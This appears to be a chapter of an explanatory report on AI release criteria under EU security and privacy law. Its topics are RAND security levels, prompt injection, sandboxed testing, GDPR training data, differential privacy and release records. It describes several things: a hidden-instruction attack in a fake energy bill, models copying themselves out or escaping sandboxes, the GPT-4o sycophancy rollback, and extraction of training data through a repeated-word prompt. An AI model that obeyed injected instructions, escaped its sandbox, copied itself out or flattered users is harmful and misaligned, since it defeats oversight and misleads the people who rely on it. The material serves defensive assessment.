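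The definition also specifies how many people and how much money the attackers have, but not their tools. The law firm Freshfields notes that AI is making it easier and quicker to find weaknesses in software and turn them into attacks. Ten professionals can therefore do more now than when the Commission published the Code in July 2025. A provider should assume the attackers have the best AI models on the market.

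The insider threats in the Code include senior managers, disgruntled employees, industrial spies and AI models that try to copy themselves out, but the Code does not specify a budget or headcount for them. When Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, it said they were not meant to stop sophisticated insiders. That disclosure was useful, but such an exclusion would be hard to reconcile with the Code.

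### RAND's security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, describes five classes of attacker and defines a security level for each. The Code's non-state threat closely matches the third class, and the Code refers providers to the report for guidance.

| Level | Attacker | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
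| SL2 | Opportunistic professionals | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 | A year | Up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion |

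The figures for SL3 describe the outside attackers. Insiders have less money and expertise but far more access.

To set the protections for each level, RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights, such as bribing an employee or exploiting outdated software. Experts scored how feasible each method was for each class of attacker, from 1 to 5. RAND then assigned each protection to the lowest level whose attacker could feasibly use the method it blocks, meaning a score above 1. Eight methods were feasible only for the two strongest classes, so a provider defending only against the Code's non-state threat can give them lower priority.

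The scores are expert opinions, not measurements, and the experts agreed more about weak attackers than about states. Even a system that meets SL3 can only "likely" stop the kind of attacker that level is meant for. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) cautions that the lists of protections are not a complete standard. A provider that claims SL3 should therefore publish who assessed its security and which protections it replaced or left out.

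No company can yet reach the top security level, whatever it spends. Nevo, who led the original RAND study, wrote in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025) that no existing facility could both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against the most capable states. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard that would let companies reach the level by 2028 or 2029. A provider that decides a model would be too dangerous in the hands of a hostile state can't truthfully claim today that its security is enough to keep the model from that state.

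### Evidence that the weights are secure

The Code lists protections for unreleased weights together with the purpose of each. A provider may substitute another method if it achieves the same purpose and the provider justifies the change to the AI Office. Several of the protections are easy to check:

- a register of every device and location that holds a copy
- encryption of at least 256-bit strength
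- a review, at least every six months, of which people and programs have access
- background checks on staff who could read or change the weights

An assessor could search the company's storage for copies missing from the register and treat a single one as a failure.

A limit on outgoing data is also easy to check, because the provider can test it by trying to exceed it. Frontier weights can take up terabytes. If a hardware device limits the connection to 1 megabit per second, a 2-terabyte file would take about 185 days to transfer. The limit would not stop someone from walking out with a disk, so the provider also has to control physical access.

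The Code's list protects weights better than know-how. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that an employee can give away a training technique in a short conversation, and a rival could use it to build a similar model. They identified 44 ways to steal such knowledge. Securing a model's weights makes that model harder to steal, but does not necessarily keep the capability from spreading.

### The exemption for weaker models

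A model is exempt from Commitment 6 if its capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model that anyone can download. A thief gains little by stealing a model that is worse than a free one. RAND relied on a narrower version of this argument, that securing particular copies of a model has no value once the model is public.

The Code doesn't specify which capabilities to compare. Suppose a downloadable model is better at coding and mathematics, but the provider's model is better at virology. Someone planning a biological attack would still want to steal the provider's model. The exemption should therefore apply only if the downloadable model is better in every dangerous area that the provider has to assess. The Code supports this reading, because it tells signatories to interpret its terms in light of the aim of reducing systemic risk. A provider could show that it qualifies by running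 both models through the same tests and finding that the downloadable model leads by more than the measurement error in each area.

The exemption also depends on other companies, since a competitor that publishes a strong model can immediately remove the duty from every weaker one. The text doesn't require the publication to be lawful, so a stolen model posted online might have the same effect. RAND found at least one case where one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

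### What ISO 27001 and SOC 2 prove

In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI cites ISO 27001 certification and SOC 2 Type II audits as evidence of security. Business customers often ask their suppliers for both.

**ISO/IEC 27001** is the international standard for managing information security. A certificate shows that an outside auditor found a working system for identifying risks, choosing protections and correcting failures. The company chooses which parts of its business the certificate covers. It also decides which of the standard's 93 listed controls it needs, and must justify any it leaves out.

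**SOC 2** is an American accountant's report on a service company's controls. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six or twelve months. The auditor tests samples and lists any exceptions, so the report contains much more detail than an ISO certificate. Companies usually show it only to customers who agree to keep it confidential.

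Both are good evidence of routine discipline, which prevents many thefts. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted thought that even amateurs could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems and poor handling of former employees, all of which an audit can catch.

But neither document shows that a company could withstand an attack by the ten professionals the Code describes. An auditor might confirm that managers reviewed access to the weights every quarter without having anyone try to steal them. The certificate may cover the customer service platform but not the research cluster where unreleased models are stored. Neither standard requires a test of whether hidden instructions can take over a chatbot. An audit covering a period that ended in June also provides no evidence about a system the company built in September.

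OpenAI's public framework also doesn't name a class of outside attacker. OpenAI may name one in its reports to the AI Office, since the Code requires providers to describe their Security Goal there. A customer can't tell from the public version whether OpenAI is trying to stop a criminal gang or a foreign intelligence agency.

A provider could still use an audit in a release criterion by specifying what it must cover. It might require, for example, a SOC 2 Type II report that covers every system holding the weights, has an audit period that ended within the last six months, and has no unresolved exceptions on access or encryption. The provider would also need to test its security with staged attacks.

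### Article 15 and the Cyber Resilience Act

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by outsiders to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures against tampering with training data and against inputs designed to cause the model to make mistakes. The provider must also tell customers what level of cybersecurity it tested for. The Act sets no specific minimum level, and the European standard meant to supply more detail is still a draft.

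The Cyber Resilience Act covers a much wider range of products, from smart doorbells to phone apps, whether or not they contain AI. It also covers remote servers that a product needs to work, if the manufacturer is responsible for their software. The energy chatbot would generally fall outside the Act if customers reached it only through a website. If the provider sold it as a phone app, the Act would cover the app and the provider's servers that the app relies on.

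Manufacturers have had to report some problems under the Cyber Resilience Act since 11 September 2026, but most of its duties start on 11 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). That is nine days after Article 15 of the AI Act starts to apply to stand-alone high-risk systems. A product that both laws cover can satisfy Article 15's cybersecurity requirement by meeting the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements, if its declaration of conformity shows that it reaches the level Article 15 requires. It must still meet Article 15's requirements for accuracy and robustness.

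Fines for breaking the Cyber Resilience Act's main requirements can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The guidance on the Act that the Commission published in July 2026 isn't binding, but authorities will probably follow it, according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026).

### From "no known exploitable vulnerabilities" to a release criterion

The European Parliament and Council's *Annexes to the Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* require manufacturers, where applicable and on the basis of a risk assessment, to sell products "without known exploitable vulnerabilities". Sorena's compliance guide *Known exploitable vulnerabilities at launch* explains that a product need not be free of all vulnerabilities. Under the regulation, a vulnerability is exploitable if an attacker could effectively use it under practical operating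 conditions.

Suppose the chatbot's phone app contains a picture-viewing component with a published flaw that lets a malicious image take over the phone. If customers can open photos that other people send them, the flaw is exploitable. If the app uses the component only to display the energy company's logo, the flaw probably isn't exploitable.

To turn the duty into a release criterion, the provider has to decide where it will look for known flaws, who will judge whether they are exploitable and what happens when nobody has judged. The entry might read:

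> No more than 24 hours before releasing a phone app, the provider checks every component of the release version for known vulnerabilities, using the EU and US vulnerability databases, its suppliers' security notices and its own unresolved reports. A security engineer from outside the app team decides whether each vulnerability is exploitable and records the reason. The app passes if no exploitable vulnerability remains. A vulnerability that nobody has assessed counts as exploitable. If the release is delayed by more than 24 hours, the provider repeats the check.

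Because the requirement covers only "known" flaws, it could give providers a reason not to look for them. The Act limits this incentive by requiring manufacturers to list their components and test their products regularly. A provider should also set a minimum amount of testing before release, since an empty list of flaws is little evidence of security if nobody has searched for them.

An AI tool that looks for security flaws might report 400 suspected flaws the night before a release, most of them false alarms. If each one counted as exploitable until an engineer had assessed it, the provider might never release anything. The provider could reasonably treat a report from its own tool as a known vulnerability only once the tool or a person had exploited the flaw, provided that it set a deadline for checking the remaining reports.

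The Act has separate rules for flaws that attackers use after launch. A manufacturer that learns of such a flaw must send an early warning "without undue delay and in any event within 24 hours", as TechInformed's *Manufacturers face 24-hour EU cyber reporting deadline from September* reports.

### Prompt injection

In a **prompt injection** attack, someone hides instructions in content that an AI system reads. For example, a fraudster might send customers a fake energy bill containing an instruction, in white text on a white background, for a chatbot to recommend paying a different account. When a customer uploads the bill and asks whether it is correct, the chatbot may follow the hidden instruction because language models don't reliably separate instructions from the material they are working on.

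Unlike most software flaws, prompt injection cannot be traced to a specific location and repaired. Thiergart and colleagues describe reliable detection of hostile content as an open research problem and consider the best available defences insufficient against sophisticated attackers.

Published attack success rates vary widely with the task and the attacker's persistence. In its November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic reported that attackers on a demanding benchmark succeeded about 1 time in 20 with a single attempt and about a third of the time with ten. In the Opus 4.6 card three months later, no attack worked in one set of coding tests. But when the model operated a computer through its screen, attackers with 200 attempts succeeded in more than half of the scenarios, even with additional safeguards. Companies and attackers now have newer models, so these figures are better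 evidence of how much the setting matters than of current rates.

Low attack success rates can reflect weak tests. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere examined 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

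On a literal reading of the Cyber Resilience Act, almost any product in which a language model reads outside content has a known exploitable vulnerability, so nobody could legally sell it. A provider might answer that prompt injection is a general weakness of the technology, and that only a specific attack that works on its product counts. This reading is more practical, but it would let a provider release a product it fully expects attackers to take over. The Act's reference to a risk assessment leaves room for a middle position, in which the provider assumes some injections will succeed and shows that they can't do serious harm.

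For the energy chatbot, that would lead to different criteria for different harms:

| What a hidden instruction might cause | Protection | Release criterion |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot reveals another customer's data | Its login opens only the current customer's record | Testers who control every command the chatbot sends still can't open another record |
| The chatbot redirects a refund | The customer must confirm new bank details on a separate screen | No change goes through without that confirmation |
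| The chatbot gives false advice about a bill | Filters and training, which sometimes fail | Expert attackers can't produce the advice within a set number of hours |

The first two protections are ordinary software, so they work even if an attacker has complete control of the model. That is much stronger evidence of security than a low attack rate. The most dangerous combination is an AI system that can read private data, receives content from strangers and can send information out, which the programmer Simon Willison has called the "lethal trifecta". A provider can often remove one of the three, though the product may become less useful.

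The third harm still needs a measured limit, and the better measures are how much effort it takes to find a working attack and how quickly the provider can block it afterwards. A failure rate would be misleading, because a fraudster who finds one working instruction can put it in 10,000 fake bills.

Article 15 fits prompt injection better than the Cyber Resilience Act does, because it requires appropriate measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks rather than the absence of a known flaw. It would apply to the voice version of the chatbot that infers distress, but not to the text version.

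### Test environments with network access

Testing can be dangerous, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. The Code requires providers to give evaluators, where appropriate, the version of a model with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators need that version to measure what the model can do, but it is also the most likely to carry out an attack if it escapes.

The Code requires signatories to use sandboxes, which are isolated environments for running software, to reduce the risk that a model copies itself to outside systems. They must also secure the tests, but the Code doesn't describe how, and Commitment 6 mainly covers theft and unauthorised access. A model could attack another company from inside a sandbox without copying its own weights anywhere. Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model only after the harm has happened, normally within five days of learning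 about the model's involvement, or two days if the breach seriously disrupts critical infrastructure.

In May 2026, OpenAI wrote that it runs models in sandboxes "with restricted egress by default", meaning limits on outgoing connections. An assessor would need to know which connections remain open, who can grant an exception and whether anyone has tried to get around the limits. Before running an unreleased model with network access, a provider should be able to show that:

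- the test needs a real network, and a closed copy of the relevant websites would not be enough
- the model can reach only listed addresses, and equipment outside its control enforces the list
- the environment contains no passwords or keys that work anywhere else
- skilled people, helped by the strongest model already cleared for such work, have tried to break out using the same tools and failed
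- monitoring cuts the connection automatically, and did so within a set time, such as 60 seconds, in every staged escape
- a named person is on duty who can stop the test and contact anyone it might affect

If the list of permitted addresses includes a public site for downloading software, the model could attack that site or use it to reach others. A read-only copy of the site inside the test environment is safer.

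The weak point in this evidence is that the new model may be better at hacking than everyone who tested the sandbox. The provider can reduce this risk by running the model offline first, then against simulated targets on a closed network, and only then with outside access. If the earlier tests show that the model can find unknown flaws in the kind of software used to sandbox it, the provider should keep it off any network with a route to the internet.

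Testing a model without internet access may worsen its performance and lead the provider to underestimate it. The model may also recognise that the targets are simulated. But the provider can correct for an underestimate with a safety margin and more testing, whereas an escape would harm outsiders who never agreed to take part.

Thiergart and colleagues would go further and physically separate the whole network used for training and internal work from outside networks. Their draft doesn't include protections specifically for models that act against their developers, but they expect to add these in later versions.

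## Privacy requirements before release

Privacy law limits what a company may do with personal data, even when the data is secure from outsiders. In the EU, those limits apply long before release. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person, including a public post under someone's real name.

Most GDPR duties fall on the **controller**, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. When the energy chatbot answers a question about a bill, the controller is normally the energy company. If the chatbot's provider keeps the chats to train its next model, it becomes a controller too.

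### A lawful basis for training data

A controller needs one of six legal grounds, such as consent. A developer that collects text from millions of web pages can't ask everyone who appears in them, so it usually relies on its "legitimate interest" in building the model. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) explains how to judge such a claim. (The EDPB, or European Data Protection Board, brings together the EU's national privacy authorities.) The developer must show that:

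- its interest is lawful, clearly stated and real
- it needs the personal data, and no less intrusive method would work
- the interests and rights of the people concerned do not outweigh its own

Suppose the provider wants to train the chatbot on 200,000 customers' past chats so that it explains bills better. Explaining bills better is a legitimate interest, but it may not require real chats. The provider could train one version on invented chats and another on the chats of customers who have agreed, then compare the error rates. If the two versions do equally well, the provider has no good argument for using everyone else's chats.

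The last condition depends partly on what people expect. Someone who asks about a bill may not expect the provider to train a product on the conversation. The EDPB suggests measures that could help a provider meet this condition, such as letting people opt out before training starts, because removing one person's data from a finished model is difficult.

Legitimate interest alone is not enough to process sensitive data, such as information about health. The controller also needs one of a short list of exceptions. For a chat in which a customer discloses suicidal thoughts, the realistic exception is explicit consent. The EU's Court of Justice has held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the ban on processing sensitive data, unless an exception applies. Any large collection of web pages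 almost certainly contains somebody's medical history. On a strict reading, many of today's language models may therefore have been trained unlawfully. The EDPB left this question out of its opinion.

### What the digital omnibus would change

The EU may soon relax these rules. The data protection half of its "digital omnibus" is still a proposal, although the half that amended the AI Act took effect in July 2026. The member states agreed on their position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). In *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, Rudl (2026) expects the European Parliament to have its position in February 2027, after which negotiations on a final text can begin.

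The Council's text would add Article 88bis to the GDPR, confirming that companies may rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Daten-Omnibus* that sensitive data could remain in a training set only if it got there incidentally. A company that found such data would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's outputs and away from third parties.

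The campaign group noyb objects that the change would make AI processing "automatically" lawful (noyb's *AI*). This seems overstated because, as Cornelißen notes, the legal ground Article 88bis relies on still requires a company to weigh its interests against other people's. But noyb correctly points out that the right to object, which the Council presents as a safeguard, already exists.

White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council would also keep the definition of personal data but add a rule on data in which codes replace names. Such data would not count as personal for a recipient who cannot identify the people behind the codes. A company that bought coded chats might then be able to train on them outside the GDPR.

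Developers should not plan a release around this text. By April 2026 the member states had rejected the AI article altogether in their draft, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*, and Parliament could still change the text.

### Design, impact assessment and consultation

Under Article 25 of the GDPR, a controller must build in data protection when it decides how a system will work. By default, the system may use only the data that each purpose requires. For example, a chatbot might delete chats after 90 days and use them for training only if the user turns that setting on. Controllers may take cost and the state of the art into account, so two assessors could disagree about whether 90 days is too long.

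Article 35 requires a **data protection impact assessment** before any processing that is likely to pose a high risk to people. The controller describes the processing, explains why it is necessary and proportionate, assesses the risks and lists its safeguards. An energy company would probably need one for a chatbot that handles thousands of disclosures about mental health. In April 2026 the EDPB published a draft template for these assessments (EDPB, *Enhancing compliance and consistency*, 2026), which was open for comment until 9 June (A&O Shearman, *EDPB publishes draft DPIA template for public consultation*, 2026). A common format makes assessments easier to compare, but it doesn't set a threshold for passing them.

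If a high risk would remain despite the safeguards, Article 36 requires the controller to consult the national authority before it starts processing the data. The authority has eight weeks to give written advice, or 14 in complex cases, and can ban the processing. This is the closest EU privacy law comes to outside control over release. But the controller itself decides whether the remaining risk is high, so one that rates it "medium" does not have to consult. A stricter company could define "high" in advance, for instance as any known way for one customer to obtain another's health data.

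Skipping the assessment can bring a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum fine for using personal data without a lawful basis is twice as high.

### California's risk assessments

Since 1 January 2026, California has also required many businesses to assess privacy risks before they begin certain kinds of data processing. The requirement covers six categories, according to Morgan Lewis' *CCPA Risk Assessment Requirements and Best Practices* (2026). These include selling personal information, processing sensitive information, and using or training automated tools for "significant decisions", according to JD Supra's *California’s 2026 CCPA Regulations*. A bank that trains a tool to approve loans would need an assessment before using applicants' data.

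Businesses have until the end of 2027 to assess processing that began before 2026, according to Alston & Bird (2026). They must send the California Privacy Protection Agency summary information about their 2026 and 2027 assessments by 1 April 2028. An executive must certify the assessments under penalty of perjury, as Taft notes in *New CCPA Risk Assessment Requirements Now In Effect* (2026). The agency and the attorney general can demand the full reports at any time, according to the privacy think tank FPF (2025).

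California comes closer than the GDPR to stating what the assessment should decide. Under the state's regulations, the goal is to restrict or prohibit processing if the risks to consumers' privacy outweigh the benefits. But the business weighs the risks and benefits itself and has no duty to consult the agency when they are nearly balanced. The state's privacy act also excludes most information that people have made public, so it has much less effect than the GDPR on models trained on web pages.

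### When a model counts as anonymous

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information. If a company can show that its finished model is anonymous, it can run the model without a legal ground for the personal data used in training. The EDPB rejected some developers' argument that every model is anonymous because it contains numerical parameters and no readable records, since people can sometimes recover personal data from those parameters.

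A model counts as anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, there is an "insignificant" likelihood both of someone extracting their data directly from the model and of someone obtaining it through queries, even by accident. The company must consider all the means that it or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given the cost and time involved, the available technology and what other information an attacker might have. A model that anyone can download must therefore be more resistant to attack than a model that only a few employees can use. A model built to imitate a particular person's voice can never count as anonymous.

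The EDPB gave no figure for "insignificant", so assessors could disagree about a borderline model. However, the words "for any data subject" mean they cannot rely on an average. A model that will output one person's home address is not anonymous, even if it reveals nothing about 999,999 others.

A regulator that receives a claim of anonymity may ask for:

- the impact assessment, or the reasons for not doing one
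- any advice from the company's data protection officer, who monitors its compliance with privacy law
- the safeguards for each source of training data, with web addresses, and the attacks they were meant to stop
- the ratio of training data to model parameters, because a model with many parameters and little data may memorise more
- reports on who attacked the model, when, how and with what result
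- what the company told customers about the remaining risks

If these documents don't show that the company's measures were effective, the authority can find that the company failed to demonstrate compliance, even if nobody has extracted anything from the model. A company that wants to rely on anonymity should therefore assemble the documents before release.

### If the training was unlawful

An authority that finds that a model was trained unlawfully can fine the company, suspend the processing or order the company to delete some or all of the data. It can also order the company to delete the model if that is proportionate, and may consider whether the company could fix the problem by retraining. The US Federal Trade Commission used a similar remedy in 2021, when it made the photo app Everalbum delete its face recognition models after accusing it of deceiving its users.

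Without such an order, the effect on release depends on what the model retains and who runs it.

| Situation | Effect under the EDPB's opinion |
|---|---|
| The model retains personal data, and its developer runs it | Authorities decide case by case. Unlawful training counts against the developer if it relies on legitimate interest to run the model |
| The model retains personal data, and another company runs it | That company must make an appropriate check that the developer trained the model lawfully |
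| The model is anonymous | The GDPR does not apply to running the model, but the authority can still act against the developer over the training |

An energy company that licenses a chatbot should therefore ask where the training data came from and whether a court or regulator has found a breach. Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system that processes personal data must declare that it complies with EU data protection law. The European Data Protection Board does not treat that declaration as conclusive, so a customer should not rely on it alone.

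Under the EDPB's treatment of anonymous models, a developer could train a model unlawfully, anonymise it and keep selling it, with a fine as the main penalty. This gives a careless developer an advantage over a competitor that spent a year obtaining consent, although the EDPB can argue that an anonymous model no longer exposes anyone's personal data.

### Testing what a model remembers

In an **extraction test**, testers give a model the beginning of a passage from its training data and check whether it produces the rest. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues ran this test on several of Google's Gemma models in *VaultGemma* (2025). They sampled about a million passages, gave each model the first 50 tokens (words or parts of words) of each passage and compared the next 50 it produced with the original. They counted a passage as memorised if the model reproduced it exactly or with up to 10% of the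 text changed. All the conventionally trained models had memorised some passages, though newer models had memorised fewer. The researchers found no memorised text in VaultGemma, a small model with a special privacy protection.

Finding no copying in a million passages is strong evidence that this kind of copying is rare, but it doesn't prove that it never happens. With 95% confidence, the true rate could be as high as three in a million. VaultGemma's training data contained 13 trillion tokens, or about 130 billion passages of 100 tokens. If the sample was representative, the model could have memorised up to 390,000 of them.

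A **membership inference** test checks whether someone can tell that a particular record was in the training data. Revealing this can be harmful even if the model never reveals the record's contents. If a clinic trained a model only on patients with HIV, learning that a neighbour's record was in the data would reveal the diagnosis. An attacker usually measures how well the model predicts the record, then compares this with how well models trained without it predict it.

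Membership inference attacks have had mixed results on large language models. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan et al., 2024) tested models with up to 12 billion parameters and found that most attacks barely beat guessing. Hayes and colleagues (2025) then built a stronger attack by training many comparison models with up to a billion parameters. The attack worked, but in realistic settings it ranked a training record above an outside record less than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

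Such averages can hide serious leaks. Suppose an attack identifies 1% of training records with certainty and guesses on the rest. Given one training record and one record from outside the training data, it would rank the training record higher 50.5% of the time, which looks harmless. But if the provider trained on 200,000 customers' chats, the attack would expose 2,000 customers. The provider should therefore report how many training records the attack identifies when it wrongly flags very few records from outside the training data, such as one in 1,000.

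A failed attack is weak evidence of privacy because a better one may succeed. The EDPB tells regulators that passing tests against known attacks "can only be evidence for the resistance to those attacks". In 2023, for example, ordinary prompts rarely made ChatGPT repeat its training data. But when Nasr and colleagues, in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, asked it to repeat a single word forever, it eventually began to produce memorised text instead, some of which included people's contact details. For about $200, they recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages. OpenAI's training had made the chatbot less likely to recite the text but had not removed it from the model.

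### Differential privacy

**Differential privacy** limits what any attack can learn, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. It is a property of the training procedure, so nobody can establish it just by testing the finished model. Let *M* be the procedure, and let *D* and *D′* be two sets of training data that are identical except for one record. The procedure is differentially private if, for every set *S* of possible results:

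Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^*ε* × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + *δ*

Adding or removing one record can make any outcome only slightly more likely. The number *ε* (epsilon) sets how much more likely, and smaller values give more privacy. The number *δ* (delta) is a tiny allowance for cases where that limit fails.

With *ε* = 2, and setting *δ* aside, one record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e², or about 7.4. An attacker who studies the model can therefore shift the odds that a record was in the training data by no more than that factor:

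- If the attacker starts at even odds, the model can raise their confidence to at most 88%.
- If they start at 1 in 1,000, it can raise it to at most about 0.7%.
- An attack that wrongly accuses 1% of outside records can identify at most 7.4% of training records.

An *ε* of 2 still permits a considerable leak in the worst case, as the 88% shows. But unlike an attack test, it gives a proven limit, provided that the developer implemented the method correctly.

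Sinha and colleagues trained VaultGemma with differential privacy from the start, with *ε* ≤ 2 and *δ* ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. At each step, they capped the influence of every training example and added random noise. So that the model could learn despite the noise, they averaged over about 518,000 examples per step, for 100,000 steps. With one billion parameters, VaultGemma was the largest open model trained entirely with differential privacy when Google released it.

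The guarantee protects a sequence of 1,024 tokens, not a person. The same document could appear in the training data up to seven times, though it appeared fewer than three times for most sources. Each copy counts separately, so for seven copies the guaranteed limit weakens to e^14, a factor of about 1.2 million, which is almost no guarantee. The guarantee weakens in the same way for someone whose address appears on many web pages. A provider that advertises a value of *ε* should state whether it protects a passage, a document or a person.

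The protection also made the model noticeably worse. The table adds a factual accuracy score, the share of a model's claims that a reference source supports, from *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026).

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B, without the protection | GPT-2 1.5B, from 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy school science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
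| Choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |
| Factual accuracy on science topics | 39.5% | 50.4% | 39.1% |

The privacy protection doesn't explain the whole gap, because Gemma 3 also had a newer training method. But a rule requiring this protection for every model would create its own safety risk, since a medical chatbot that gets more facts wrong could hurt people.

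Applying differential privacy only when adapting a model to a new task takes less computation. Sinha and colleagues warn that this can create a "false sense of security", because it doesn't protect people in the original training data. It can still protect the energy company's customers, but the provider should make clear that the guarantee covers only them.

### Two releases that regulators interrupted

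Meta planned to start training its AI on 26 June 2024, using public posts by adult Facebook and Instagram users in the EU. After the privacy group noyb filed complaints in 11 countries, the Irish Data Protection Commission asked Meta to wait, and the company paused the plan on 14 June. It also held back its Meta AI assistant in Europe. The Irish authority then asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) for its opinion on AI models.

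Meta launched the assistant in the EU in March 2025 and began training on Europeans' posts on 27 May, almost a year late. By then it had improved its notices, made its objection form easier to use and added filters to the training data and the model's outputs. The Irish authority let the training go ahead but asked for a report on whether the safeguards worked. A German consumer group sought an emergency injunction, and a court in Cologne refused it four days before training began.

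Italy's privacy authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data on 30 March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release. It said OpenAI lacked a legal basis for training on personal data and had no age checks. OpenAI blocked access from Italy, then restored it on 28 April after publishing more information, adding a way to object to training and asking users to confirm their age. In December 2024 the authority fined OpenAI €15 million. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it would appeal.

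Both regulators won changes that outsiders could easily check, such as a working objection form. Neither announced a limit on how much personal data a model could memorise, so other developers learned little about what the regulators would accept.

### From "we respect your privacy" to a signed criterion

The energy chatbot's provider can do better by naming one harm. Suppose it has shown that it needs real chats to improve the chatbot's explanations of bills. The harm is that the chatbot memorises one customer's details and reveals them to another. The provider can test for this by planting invented customers in the training data, because it then knows exactly what an attacker should be looking for. The entry might read:

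When a provider trains a model on customer chats, it excludes customers who have objected and chats that mention health, and removes names, addresses and account numbers from the rest. It then adds one chat from each of 2,995 invented customers. Each of these chats contains a random eight-digit number. The provider trains the model with differential privacy that protects all of a customer's chats together, with ε no higher than 2 and δ no higher than 1 in 10 million. Before release, testers from outside the development team try 50 times per invented customer to obtain the number from the release version, and may use the rest of that customer's chat to do so. The model passes if they obtain none of the numbers. The data protection officer signs off after checking the test results, the privacy calculation, the impact assessment and the list of objections. A missing document counts as a failure.

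The provider adds the invented numbers after the cleaning step, so they represent details that the cleaning missed. If the testers obtain none of them, the provider can be 95% confident that the same attack would work on fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the customers whose details were missed. If cleaning missed details about 2,000 of the 200,000 customers, this attack would expose fewer than two of them.

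That may still be too many for a claim of anonymity, so the entry also requires differential privacy. If this protection works properly, the testers should almost never obtain a number. A single success would therefore probably mean that the developers made a mistake in the code or the privacy calculation.

The entry doesn't cover people in the original model's training data, or customer records the chatbot looks up during a conversation. It also doesn't justify the claim "we respect your privacy". The provider could instead tell customers which chats it trains on, what it removes and how to object, and a regulator could check each of those statements.

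By signing, the data protection officer confirms that the evidence meets the criterion. The GDPR bars these officers from taking on tasks that conflict with their monitoring role, so someone else must decide whether to release the chatbot.

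## Who takes the release decision and how it is recorded

The energy chatbot's provider now has test results on suicide disclosures, hidden instructions in bills and leaked customer details. Someone has to weigh all the results, decide whether to release the new version to customers and record why.

### One release from start to finish

Suppose the provider wants to release a new version in March. The details here are invented, but large developers go through similar stages.

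| Stage | What happens | What goes on file |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | On 2 February, before testing starts, the head of customer safety fixes the pass marks | The criteria, their date and the reason for any later change |
| Evidence | The product team submits results for the exact version it wants to release | Every test run, including failures, and every tester's unresolved doubts |
| Review | A safety reviewer, a security engineer and the data protection officer check the results. None of them reports to the head of product | Their questions and the team's answers |
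| Recommendation | The reviewers recommend release, release with conditions, or refusal | The recommendation and any disagreement |
| Decision | The managing director decides, but can't release the chatbot if the head of customer safety refuses | The decision, the reasons, the conditions and a signature |

The reviewers shouldn't be in charge of the product, because someone whose bonus depends on the launch date will tend to see a borderline result as a pass. They also need enough time to review the file. If they get it the evening before an announced launch, a refusal will embarrass the company. The provider should give them a fixed period, such as five working days, and shouldn't announce a launch date until they have finished.

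The record itself can be short:

> **Chatbot version 4, decision of 16 March.** The criteria have not changed since they were fixed on 2 February. The chatbot had no failures in 2,995 conversations involving suicide disclosures, and it passed on security and privacy. One tester thought it too quick to agree with customers who plan to turn off their heating in winter. In a follow-up test, it agreed in 3 of 200 conversations. The reviewers recommend a limited release. The managing director approves release to two energy companies until 15 April, on condition that staff read every chat about heating each day. The approval lapses if anyone changes the model or its tools, or if staff find that the chatbot encouraged a customer to go without heat.

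A regulator could read this a year later and see what the company knew, including the three bad replies it accepted.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI tested an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, in several ways but still had to withdraw it within days. The company finished rolling out the update on Friday, 25 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was noticeably more sycophantic. As well as flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

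The evidence before launch had been mixed. Automated tests generally looked good, as did an A/B test in which OpenAI measured how a small number of users reacted to the new version. But some of the experts who talk with each model before launch said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update because the users who tried it seemed to like it, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

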